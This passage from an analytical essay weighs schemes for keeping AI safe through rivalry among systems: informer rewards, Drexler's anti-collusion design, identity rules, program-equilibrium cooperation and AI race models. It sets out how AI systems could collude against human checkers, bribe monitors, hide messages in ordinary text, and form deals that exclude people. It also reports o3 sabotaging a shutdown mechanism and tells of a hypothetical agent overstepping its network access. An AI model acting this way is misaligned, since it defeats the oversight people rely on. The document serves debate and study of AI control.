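Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, objected that Brin was treating AI systems too much like people. Humans care about belonging to a society because they evolved in groups over millions of years. An AI system would have no such feeling unless somebody built it in, so an invitation to join civilisation might mean nothing to it. Foresight Institute replied that civilisation offers such large advantages that joining would be the only rational choice, so the plan doesn't depend on gratitude. This is a good answer for a system that gains more from trade than it could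 take by force, but it is much less convincing for one stronger than all its trading partners combined.

*Friendlier AI through politics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised Brin's view as a bet that humans and many different AI systems, none perfectly rational or friendly, would form a political system that developed in a satisfactory direction. One commenter said he would have tried to thwart Brin if he had thought Brin could bring this about. Another wished more people were thinking as Brin did about organised arenas for debate. Brin later returned to the subject in an academic journal with *Essential (mostly neglected) questions and answers about artificial intelligence* (2022).

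OpenAI's founders made a related claim when they launched the organisation in 2015. Sam Altman compared AI with a world where most people are good and can together contain a Dr. Evil. He thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*). Altman's version needs most of the systems to be good, whereas Brin's is meant to work even if all of them are selfish, as long as each gains by catching the others.

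### Dispersed power as a framework

*Welcome New Players* is a chapter from a book by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies long-term technology. It relies on voluntary trade instead of Brin's informers. The chapter describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because markets and institutions combine the knowledge of millions of people to solve problems that no individual could. It proposes adding AI systems gradually, under rules that let every participant refuse a deal. A system would then have to trade for more resources, so people could worry less about its ultimate goals.

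The Foresight authors take the US Constitution as their model. Its framers expected officials to be ambitious and sometimes dishonest, so they gave each official only the power needed for the job and set institutions against one another. This made government slower, but the Foresight authors think avoiding tyranny is worth the delay. They would also judge an arrangement for AI by whether it prevents the worst outcomes.

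They also see a military danger in any attempt to build one dominant AI system. If a government believes that a rival country is about to gain a system that could take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such a system is impossible. A world with many AI systems, none close to dominance, would give governments less reason to attack.

This plan may not hold if one participant grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, because that participant might no longer need anyone's consent. AI agents may also be able to inspect one another's code and prove how they will behave. Such agents could keep agreements that people would find too risky to make, including agreements that exclude people.

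Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants to keep power dispersed. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he favours technologies that help people defend themselves without giving control to a central authority. But he worries that a balance among many AI systems would be unstable, because Ethereum's community has had to work deliberately to stop any one program or group from dominating the network.

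### Drexler's alternative: rival roles without rival persons

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would also set AI systems against one another, but he sees no need to make them individuals. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He says that in about 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the basic idea.

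Drexler treats intelligence as a capacity to do tasks, which developers don't have to build into a single being with its own plans. Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Several models propose designs, and others look for faults in them. City officials choose a design after hearing competing advice. Specialised agents then order materials and schedule the work, while separate systems monitor the budget and report to the officials. The arrangement could perform at a superhuman level, as large organisations already do, with none of the systems in charge.

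This fails if the proposers, critics and monitors agree to deceive the city. Drexler lists six conditions that make such collusion easier, and argues that ordinary good engineering tends to produce their opposites, which make it harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to agree | Many systems need to agree | Ask several different systems for competing answers |
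| It can succeed even if some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it | Use many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Train proposers and critics towards opposing goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Information moves through a few known channels | Connect only the parts that need to exchange information |
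| The systems deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and little is visible | Use fixed models that keep no record of earlier cases |
| All the systems know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |

Adding critics helps most when one honest critic is enough to expose a misleading plan. Suppose each critic has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plan, and the critics decide independently. The probability that the plan goes unexposed is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, with three critics and 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, with twenty. Twenty copies of one model would do far worse, because their decisions would not be independent.

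Drexler concludes that people could get reliable answers from systems they don't individually trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replies that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Drexler's argument is also easier to accept for systems that answer one question and stop than for agents that work for months. The argument assumes designers can control what information the systems receive, but a long-running agent with internet access, a memory and regular contacts loses several of the protections in the table. The design also wouldn't stop somebody else from building a single powerful agent with dangerous goals. Drexler acknowledges this and says stable safety also requires strong defences against such misuse.

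Brin wants a limited number of named AI systems to deal with one another for years in the open, but small numbers, repeated dealings and visible behaviour are all on Drexler's list of things that help collusion. A permanent name lets a court punish a cheat, but it also lets two cheats learn that they can rely on each other. Drexler avoids this by using systems without memories, though a court could not deter such a system by threatening to punish it later. The two designs might therefore suit different jobs. Systems that own things and make deals could have lasting identities, while systems that judge disputes could be isolated and keep no memories.

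### When one system reports another for fraud

Suppose two AI systems, Cedar and Maple, sell purchasing services to hospitals under Brin's scheme. Cedar reports that Maple billed a hospital for 10,000 masks when only 8,000 arrived.

**Who verifies the report?** A query to Maple's soul kernel can confirm that Maple sent the invoice, but not that any masks are missing. Somebody has to compare the invoice with the delivery records and perhaps count the boxes. Hospital staff could do this for masks, but not for a fraud spread across millions of small transactions. Other AI systems could search those transactions, but Maple's competitors would benefit if it lost its customers, and confirmation from a copy of Cedar would add little to Cedar's own report.

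A better panel, based on Drexler's principles, could consist of several unrelated models that each receive the records without the names of the accuser and the accused. They would have no contact with one another and no memory of earlier cases, so they would have little opportunity to trade favours. But someone would have to choose the models, supply the evidence and act on the verdict. Whoever did so would be a central authority, which Brin hoped to need as little as possible.

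Brin doesn't say who would provide the memory and processing power offered as rewards. Most of it belongs to data centre owners. If Maple's owner also ran the machines that Cedar used, that owner would have little reason to give Cedar more computing power. A levy on all registered systems could fund the rewards, as could a fine on Maple if Maple had its own money.

Rewarding systems with extra processing power creates another problem, because they are supposed to stay roughly equal. A system that was very good at catching others would keep getting stronger until the rest could no longer restrain it. Money that it couldn't spend on more computing would avoid this, but might be a weaker incentive.

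Cedar could gain from accusing Maple falsely, even without a reward, because it benefits if Maple loses customers. Hospitals might drop Maple as soon as they heard the accusation, which could ruin it before anyone had counted the masks. Keeping reports secret until someone had checked them would help, as would requiring a deposit that Cedar would lose if it had knowingly lied. But if the scheme also punished honest mistakes, a system that was only fairly sure of a fraud would probably not report it.

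Suppose Maple knows that Cedar has overcharged another hospital. Each can now ruin the other, so both may do better by keeping quiet. They might not need to discuss it, since each could see that the other had reported nothing. A third system could expose both and collect two rewards, unless it also had something to hide. The agreement is more likely to break down as more systems learn of the frauds, but only if those systems really have separate interests.

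Cedar and Maple might also be copies of the same model with a shared goal. Maple could then commit a small fraud so that Cedar could report it. If the reward exceeded the fine, the pair would profit.

### What counts as one individual

A reader of Brin's blog commented on the May 2026 update that a person runs on one body, but an AI system may not run on hardware of its own, so it is unclear what makes it an individual. Brin's soul kernel gives each name a fixed address, but it doesn't limit how many copies can act under that name, and it can't show that two names belong to systems with different aims. A developer could register one model under a hundred names, each with its own kernel, and an official counting kernels would mistake them for a hundred rivals.

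*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as two problems, which it calls thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each act of an AI system to a responsible human. Thick identity separates AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that caused the harm.

A story set in 2030 illustrates the difficulty. Someone asks Claude to improve a slow home internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the arrangement. The original Claude and its copies might count as eighteen agents or as one, and the models from other companies might be separate agents or parts of the same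 one.

To show why the count matters, Arbel and his co-authors imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change how Betty behaves. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only the guilty twin would fail too, because the other could carry on. Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes to protect her. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

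The same test applies to Cedar and Maple. If each cares only about its own success, a reward can set them against each other even if they started as copies. If both want the same thing and neither minds which of them achieves it, giving them separate names creates no rivalry. Sharing a model doesn't settle which case applies. Arbel and his co-authors describe two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to predict whether the two would cooperate or compete.

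There is a little evidence on whether current models care about their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But o3 also resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". The models may have been reacting to the wording, so the experiment is weak evidence that they have a settled idea of what counts as themselves.

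Arbel and his co-authors propose a legal solution that doesn't require anyone to look inside the AI systems. The systems would act through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. A managing system would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to others, such as letting one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. The law would treat every act carrying the A-corp's digital signature as the A-corp's own, whichever copy performed it.

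They expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals over time. A manager that gave broad powers to a system with different aims could lose the company's money, so it would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same aims. Where managers misjudged this, selection among A-corps would tend to remove the mistakes.

In the mask case, A-corps would make it easier to punish Maple and reward Cedar. Maple's company would have an identifiable human owner and money to pay a fine, which could fund Cedar's reward. The signed records would show which permission Maple had used. But copies with a shared goal could still run two legally rival A-corps and act as a single agent. Arbel and his co-authors expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage AI systems from creating an A-corp for every copy. Those costs wouldn't prevent a pair of A-corps from staging a fraud or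 keeping each other's secrets.

A register could make this harder by recording which model each A-corp used and who had trained it. Judges could then avoid choosing systems closely related to the accuser or the accused, although they would soon run short of unrelated ones. If a thousand registered systems used models from five developers in equal numbers, each developer would have trained the models behind two hundred of them.

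## The objection that rival AI systems would join forces

Registered names, rewards for informers and panels of unrelated judges work only if AI systems gain more by exposing one another than by covering for one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems would find a way to gain more by covering, however people set them up. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, and two of them concern rivalry.

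### Yudkowsky's argument and Drexler's reply

Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. They would all do better by cooperating than by fighting, and they could reach agreements by reasoning about one another's code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so he expects the superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with people.

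Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to designs in which one system checks another. Suppose a developer asks one AI system to design microscopic machines and a second to look for traps in the design. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let the design through. It wouldn't need to know the checker's goal, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker would have to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks a human-level intelligence couldn't do. He also describes a simpler method, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A superhuman checker could see that the new system would divide the universe between the two of them, but a human inspector would miss it.

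Drexler, who favours giving AI systems narrow tasks and few contacts, debated Yudkowsky online about whether rival systems would join forces. Yudkowsky thought it was hubris for people to expect to trap twenty much smarter entities in an outcome they all disliked. Drexler replied that people were abandoning promising safety methods because of a vague idea about what smart entities do, and that only something close to a theorem would justify abandoning them.

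Yudkowsky conceded that he had no proof, and that in some possible group of twenty superintelligences one would betray the others. He also accepted that fairly weak systems, trained by current methods, might fail to cooperate. But he asked how anyone could use them to stop somebody else's stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that a system given limited tasks can still be superb at engineering and planning. People could use such systems to build strong physical defences first, so that a hostile system that appeared later could do little harm, whatever it planned.

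Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies equally to Brin's informers and Drexler's critics. If a system's only job is engineering, its developers can set an alarm to go off whenever the system starts thinking about minds. A system that looks for lies in other systems has to think about minds and deception constantly, so its developers can't use that alarm.

### Ruthenis's common-sense version

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about code plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker people together, as when oligarchs who fear one another still live off the same population. Ruthenis attributes this to the powerful being able to negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with the weak. The weak miss most rounds of talks, so they have fewer chances to protect their interests.

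He tells a story about a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations are old enemies, and neither has any quarrel with the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead the first nation's forces into a trap if the second will protect the tribe in return. The second nation takes the offer seriously, but before it answers, its diplomats meet the first nation's several times about other matters and hint at the offer to gain an advantage. The first nation grows suspicious, so the trap becomes less likely to work. It then makes the second nation a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

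The tribe makes its mistake because its envoy knows little about the two nations' shared history and meets them only occasionally, not because it is stupid. AI systems could have the same advantage over people that the nations have over the tribe, just by communicating much faster. They might also hide messages in the wording of ordinary text. People could assign another AI system to look for these messages, but Ruthenis warns that the first one it decoded might be a convincing argument for joining the conspiracy.

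### How readable code makes promises credible

Cedar and Maple, the imaginary purchasing systems that each know of a fraud by the other, can illustrate how code might replace trust. They each choose once, at the same time, and never deal with each other again. The numbers show how much each choice is worth to them.

| | Maple keeps quiet | Maple reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar keeps quiet** | Cedar 2, Maple 2 | Cedar 0, Maple 3 |
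| **Cedar reports** | Cedar 3, Maple 0 | Cedar 1, Maple 1 |

If Maple keeps quiet, Cedar gets 3 by reporting and 2 by keeping quiet. If Maple reports, Cedar gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. Reporting is better for Cedar either way, and the same is true for Maple, so both report and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who wants AI systems to police one another is trying to put them in one.

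*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game by letting each player submit a program that can read the other's. Suppose Cedar submits a program that keeps quiet if Maple's program is identical to its own and reports otherwise. If Maple submits the same program, both keep quiet and get 2. If Maple submits anything else, Cedar reports, and Maple gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, even though they will never meet again and neither trusts the other.

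Tennenholtz proved a similar result: any number of players can sustain any outcome their strategies can produce, provided each gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. For Cedar and Maple that minimum is 1. Mutual reporting also remains stable, because if Cedar's program always reports, Maple can't do better than report too. Readable code therefore makes a conspiracy possible but not certain.

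This version is fragile. Programmers often add comments, which the computer ignores, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one extra comment would make two such programs treat each other as strangers. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore designed a program called FairBot, which keeps quiet only if it can prove that the other program will keep quiet too. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this. The theorem concerns statements for which a formal system can prove "if this is provable, it is true". For any such statement, the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then has four steps:

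1. Cedar keeps quiet if it finds a proof that Maple will.
2. Maple keeps quiet if it finds a proof that Cedar will.
3. So if a proof exists that both will keep quiet, both do.
4. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Given enough time, Cedar and Maple find it and keep quiet.

The two programs' developers could have written them in different languages. FairBot also never keeps quiet for a program that reports it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements.

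FairBot keeps quiet even for a program that would keep quiet whatever happened, so it passes up the payoff of 3 it could get by reporting that program. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would report a program that always reports. PrudentBot keeps quiet for FairBot and for copies of itself, but reports programs that always keep quiet. Barasz and colleagues compare exploiting such programs to having a cold. The host owes the virus nothing for not mutating into something worse, because the virus isn't responding to what the host will decide. They add that a virus able to predict its host's behaviour would be worth negotiating with. People who can't read an AI system's code, or make their own choices depend on it, might be in the same position as the ordinary virus.

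Another method is to simulate the other program to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise copies what the other program does in the simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation can't produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

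Systems that reason alike may be able to collude without reading each other's code. Suppose Cedar thinks that Maple will make the same choice as Cedar with probability *q*. Keeping quiet is then worth 2*q* on average, and reporting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Keeping quiet is better if *q* is above 0.75, and it might well be for copies of one model. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because Cedar's choice doesn't cause Maple's, and reporting is still worth 1 more whatever Maple has chosen.

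Ruthenis expects even unrelated superintelligences to predict one another this way, arguing that good reasoners become more alike as they improve. This is a much stronger assumption than that copies will reason alike. Two excellent reasoners can still choose differently if they have different goals or know different things.

### Building a successor that serves both

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with companies that can trade or merge. Companies that trade must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this work, but they must get managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai suggested that AI systems could avoid both problems by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own.

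Suppose one system's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to calculate digits of pi. Each owns 25 mines and 25 data centres. The paperclip maker values a mine at 1 and a data centre at 0.2, and the pi calculator values them the other way round. If they leave each other alone, each values its own holdings at 25 + 5 = 30.

A war would destroy 40 percent of the mines and data centres, leaving the winner with 30 of each, worth 36 to either system. With equal chances of winning, each system could expect 18 from fighting. A successor that gave both goals equal weight would use all 50 mines for paperclips and all 50 data centres for pi, so each original system would get 50. Even with an 80 percent chance of victory, the paperclip maker could expect only 28.8 from a war.

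The two systems could also reach 50 each by swapping mines for data centres. But then each would have to watch the other forever, in case, for example, the paperclip maker used its mines to build weapons. If they build a successor together instead, they only have to check its goals during construction, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running. He thought whole societies of AI systems might merge into one for this reason.

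Less than two months later, Dai published two counterexamples to his own idea in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In the first, a paperclip maker and a staple maker each need at least 60 percent of the universe and get no value from less, so they can't both succeed. If a successor had a 51 percent chance of succeeding with paperclips and a 49 percent chance with staples, it would maximise the average of their two goals by always choosing paperclips, and the staple maker would refuse to merge. Tossing a coin would satisfy both makers, but a successor that maximises an average has no reason to toss one. To merge, they would have to build a system that broke the usual rules of rational choice.

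In the second counterexample, two systems hold different beliefs about the combination to a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar that they could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either. It would spend the dollar elsewhere and leave the safe shut, so both systems would rather stay separate.

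Neither problem rules out a more complicated deal. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai still thought it likely that AI systems would coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people. A bigger obstacle is that current models don't contain written goals that anyone could average. Two systems could negotiate over a successor's behaviour instead, but they would need to know how to build a system that reliably did what they had agreed. This is the alignment problem, which people haven't solved, and an AI system that hadn't solved it either would have as much reason as people do to fear its successor.

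Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences would solve it. He argues that people who had the solution could build an aligned system and would not need to play dangerous ones off against each other.

### Rivals that keep competing and leave people out

Rival AI systems might not need to merge, or even make peace, to cooperate against people. European powers fought one another repeatedly during the colonial period, yet they divided much of Africa with little fighting among themselves. They often abandoned local allies in the deals they made with each other. AI systems could likewise compete hard for customers and computing power while agreeing on how little to leave for people. Because they would still be real rivals, a competition regulator might not notice the agreement.

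An AI system allied with the weaker side may switch sides for a better offer. Suppose Maple and Cedar are rival AI systems, and people offer Maple 10 to report a fraud whose exposure would cost Cedar 30. Cedar can offer Maple 11 to stay silent and still be 19 better off than if Maple reported it. People can prevent this by offering Maple more than 30, or by making Maple doubt that Cedar will pay.

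Weaker parties don't always lose. Siam lay between British and French colonies and gave up territory to both, but it stayed independent, partly because each power preferred a buffer to a shared border. The Amish in the United States can negotiate lower medical fees because their communities expel members who sue, which makes a promise not to sue believable. People could try to make their promises to AI systems believable too, for example by passing a law that guaranteed payment to any system that exposed a plot. Such a law would help AI systems trust people, but it wouldn't help people check whether the systems would keep their own promises.

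### Where the argument could fail

**Proof of what is running.** In Tennenholtz's game, one computer receives and runs both programs. Outside the game, Maple could show Cedar a harmless program and run a different one. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate, and answered "no, not yet", mainly because reliable exchange of code is an artificial condition.

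A data centre owner could certify which model its machines were running, or refuse to, but the system's instructions and memories also affect what it does. Anyone who wants AI systems to stay rivals therefore has a reason to deny them such certificates. This creates a difficulty for Brin, whose soul kernel would give conspiring systems part of the proof they lack.

Two systems could avoid having to inspect each other by building a successor at a site they both monitored and transferring their property to it a little at a time. But training the successor might take a large data centre, and this would be hard to hide while people still ran data centres.

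Two AI systems that conspired against people couldn't rely on a court to enforce their agreement. If one later became stronger, it could take the other's share of the gains, and a system that expected this might refuse to join. The two could build a successor to enforce the agreement, but that would solve the problem only if neither could cheat while building it.

The same difficulty affects deals between AI systems and people. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI systems would compromise with people too, because war usually costs more than trade, whatever the two sides value. Suppose AI systems had a 90 percent chance of winning a war over property worth 100, and the war would cost each side 5. Fighting would leave the AI systems with 85 on average and people with 5, so both would prefer any peaceful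 deal that left people with between 5 and 15. But the AI systems could use their gains to grow stronger and then demand the rest. Anyone who thinks AI systems could permanently bind one another to a deal has to explain why they couldn't bind themselves to one with people. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people couldn't verify the AI systems' promise.

During the debate between Yudkowsky and Drexler, another participant argued that two systems that both wanted to rebuild the galaxy would be enemies, and that any alliance between them would be temporary. Whether this is right depends on how each system values the other's victory. Suppose two systems, Cedar and Maple, could form an alliance and toss a coin for the universe. If Cedar values its own victory at 1, Maple's at −1 and victory for neither at 0, the coin toss is worth 0 on average, so Cedar gains nothing by joining Maple. If Cedar doesn't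 mind Maple winning and values that at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5, so Cedar gains by joining.

Rival AI systems are more likely to join forces if their goals merely differ than if they are exactly opposite. Yudkowsky accepted that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he doubted that anyone could train goals so precisely. A system with modest goals, such as finishing its current task, is harder to recruit because an offer of half the universe would not help it achieve them.

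Whether a system gains by reporting a shared plan depends on how likely it thinks the others are to report it. Suppose twenty systems plan to seize property worth 100 and share it equally, so that each would get 5. If any of them reports the plan, people switch off the rest and give the informer 2. A system that thinks each of the other nineteen has a 5 percent chance of reporting gives the plan only a 38 percent chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁹). Keeping quiet would then earn it about 1.9 on average, so it should report. If it puts each system's chance of reporting at 1 percent, the plan has an 83 percent chance of staying secret. Keeping quiet would then earn it about 4.1 on average, so it should do that.

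A conspiracy that would hold if its members were sure of one another can therefore collapse if they have doubts. Readable code matters so much to Yudkowsky's argument because it could make each system nearly certain of what the other nineteen would do. Some of the twenty might also care about people and report the conspiracy without being offered a reward.

Dividing the gains among many systems is also difficult. Barasz and colleagues listed as an open problem how even three agents would agree to split a prize by majority vote, if they could read one another's code. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer B 60 percent, and A can then offer C more than the 40 percent C would have kept.

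### Which steps need superintelligence

| Step | What it requires | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping quiet about each other's misconduct | Each expects the other to keep quiet | No, people do this |
| Cooperating with an exact copy | A way to confirm that both are running the same model with similar instructions | No |
| Negotiating faster than people can follow | Speed and a private channel | No |
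| Proving what a different system will do from its code | A far better understanding of AI models than people have | Probably |
| Predicting an unrelated system without any contact | Very similar reasoning, or an excellent model of the other system | Probably |
| Building a successor with agreed goals | A solution to the alignment problem | Probably, unless people solve it first |

The steps that don't need superintelligence are enough for many ordinary frauds, and perhaps for the kind of exclusion Ruthenis describes. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that any group of advanced AI systems would act as one, depends on the last three rows, for which nobody has a working example with systems as complicated as current AI models.

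Drexler and Yudkowsky agree on more than their debate suggests. Both think limited systems can fail to cooperate, and neither relies on rivalry among powerful, independent AI agents to keep people safe. They disagree about whether limited systems could build adequate defences before somebody created the powerful agents. Brin's plan and the Foresight plan are more exposed to the objection, because they need independent agents to remain rivals for as long as people depend on them.

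Separately trained models would be worse at predicting one another than copies of one model would be, and their separate owners could restrict contact between them. These barriers would matter most while AI systems still needed people to prove what other systems were running.

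## The objection that rivalry makes AI development more dangerous

Some critics worry that rival companies would compete too hard, whereas Yudkowsky worries that rival AI systems would stop competing. A developer that spends six months testing a model for hidden flaws may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that spends one month. The winner of the race collects all the profits but shares the harm from a catastrophic flaw with everyone else. A breakup that creates another competitor could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even while it stops any one company from gaining decisive power.

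### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known version of this argument, a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

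Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. A second team has a capability of only 1.2 but scores 0.7 and wins because it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster, so the world faces a 50 percent chance of disaster.

When *µ* is small, teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners often decides the race. When *µ* is large, it rarely does.

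Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to another team as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, so it gains *ε* × *es*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

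*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. An extra team doesn't change the benefit of cutting corners. It does make each team less likely to be the winner whose carelessness causes the disaster, so each team gives that danger less weight.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when hostility is at its maximum (*e* = 1):

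| What the teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the table has two exceptions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capability matters a great deal, teams choose complete safety whether there are two or five. And if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk when *µ* is 10. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

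When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety precautions depend on how far it is ahead of the second team. The leader cuts precautions just far enough that the second team would rather lose than take the risks needed to catch up. With more teams, the gap between the top two tends to be smaller, so the leader takes more risk.

Reducing hostility lowers the risk whenever there is any. With five teams and *µ* = 2, halving hostility (*e*) cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent when teams know nobody's capability, and from about 67 to about 45 percent when they know only their own or everyone's. More knowledge generally raises the risk. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, and at maximum hostility they are least safe when they know everyone's. With low hostility and a small *µ*, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its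 own.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that groups should merge. They thought dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could forget each other's capabilities. Two companies formed by splitting OpenAI could hardly do that, because they would start with the same model and know each other's researchers.

In the model, no team can inspect, expose or stop another, so it leaves out the benefit that supporters of rivalry care about most. This omission matters if AI systems do harm gradually, through fraud or sabotage that someone could catch, because rivals would have time to act. But if the first sufficiently powerful system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, rivals would only push its developer to hurry.

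### How many rivals are most dangerous?

In later models, competition can make developers reckless, but the effect of each extra competitor varies from model to model. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that larger groups of developers need regulation in a wider range of circumstances, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team wins the race.

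Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present the closest model to a breakup in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well try to win.

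One of those three economists had earlier reached a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each developer chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the least careful developer determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be fairly cautious. If there are two, each is tempted to loosen its restrictions a little to get ahead. With more developers, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins, so the temptation can shrink.

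The strength of the temptation is proportional to

(*N* − 1) × *π* / (*N* × (*N* + *π*)),

where *N* is the number of developers and *π* is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth a tenth of that loss (*π* = 0.1), the temptation falls by about a third when the number of developers goes from two to five. But if winning is worth ten times the loss, it rises by 28 percent. So two rivals are the worst case only if the developers fear catastrophe at least as much as they want to win. If a small technical advantage is enough to decide the contest, Polborn found, everyone drops all restrictions even when the prize is tiny.

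Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to put numbers on the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms every human scientist. Delay is useful because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

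*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the rate at which developers discount future profits, *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* now means the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects each developer's incentive to take the prize from the others. An industry that set one pace for all its members would accept the delay in return for a reduction of only *r*, since some developer would win the prize anyway.

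Gan's main scenario gives these results:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
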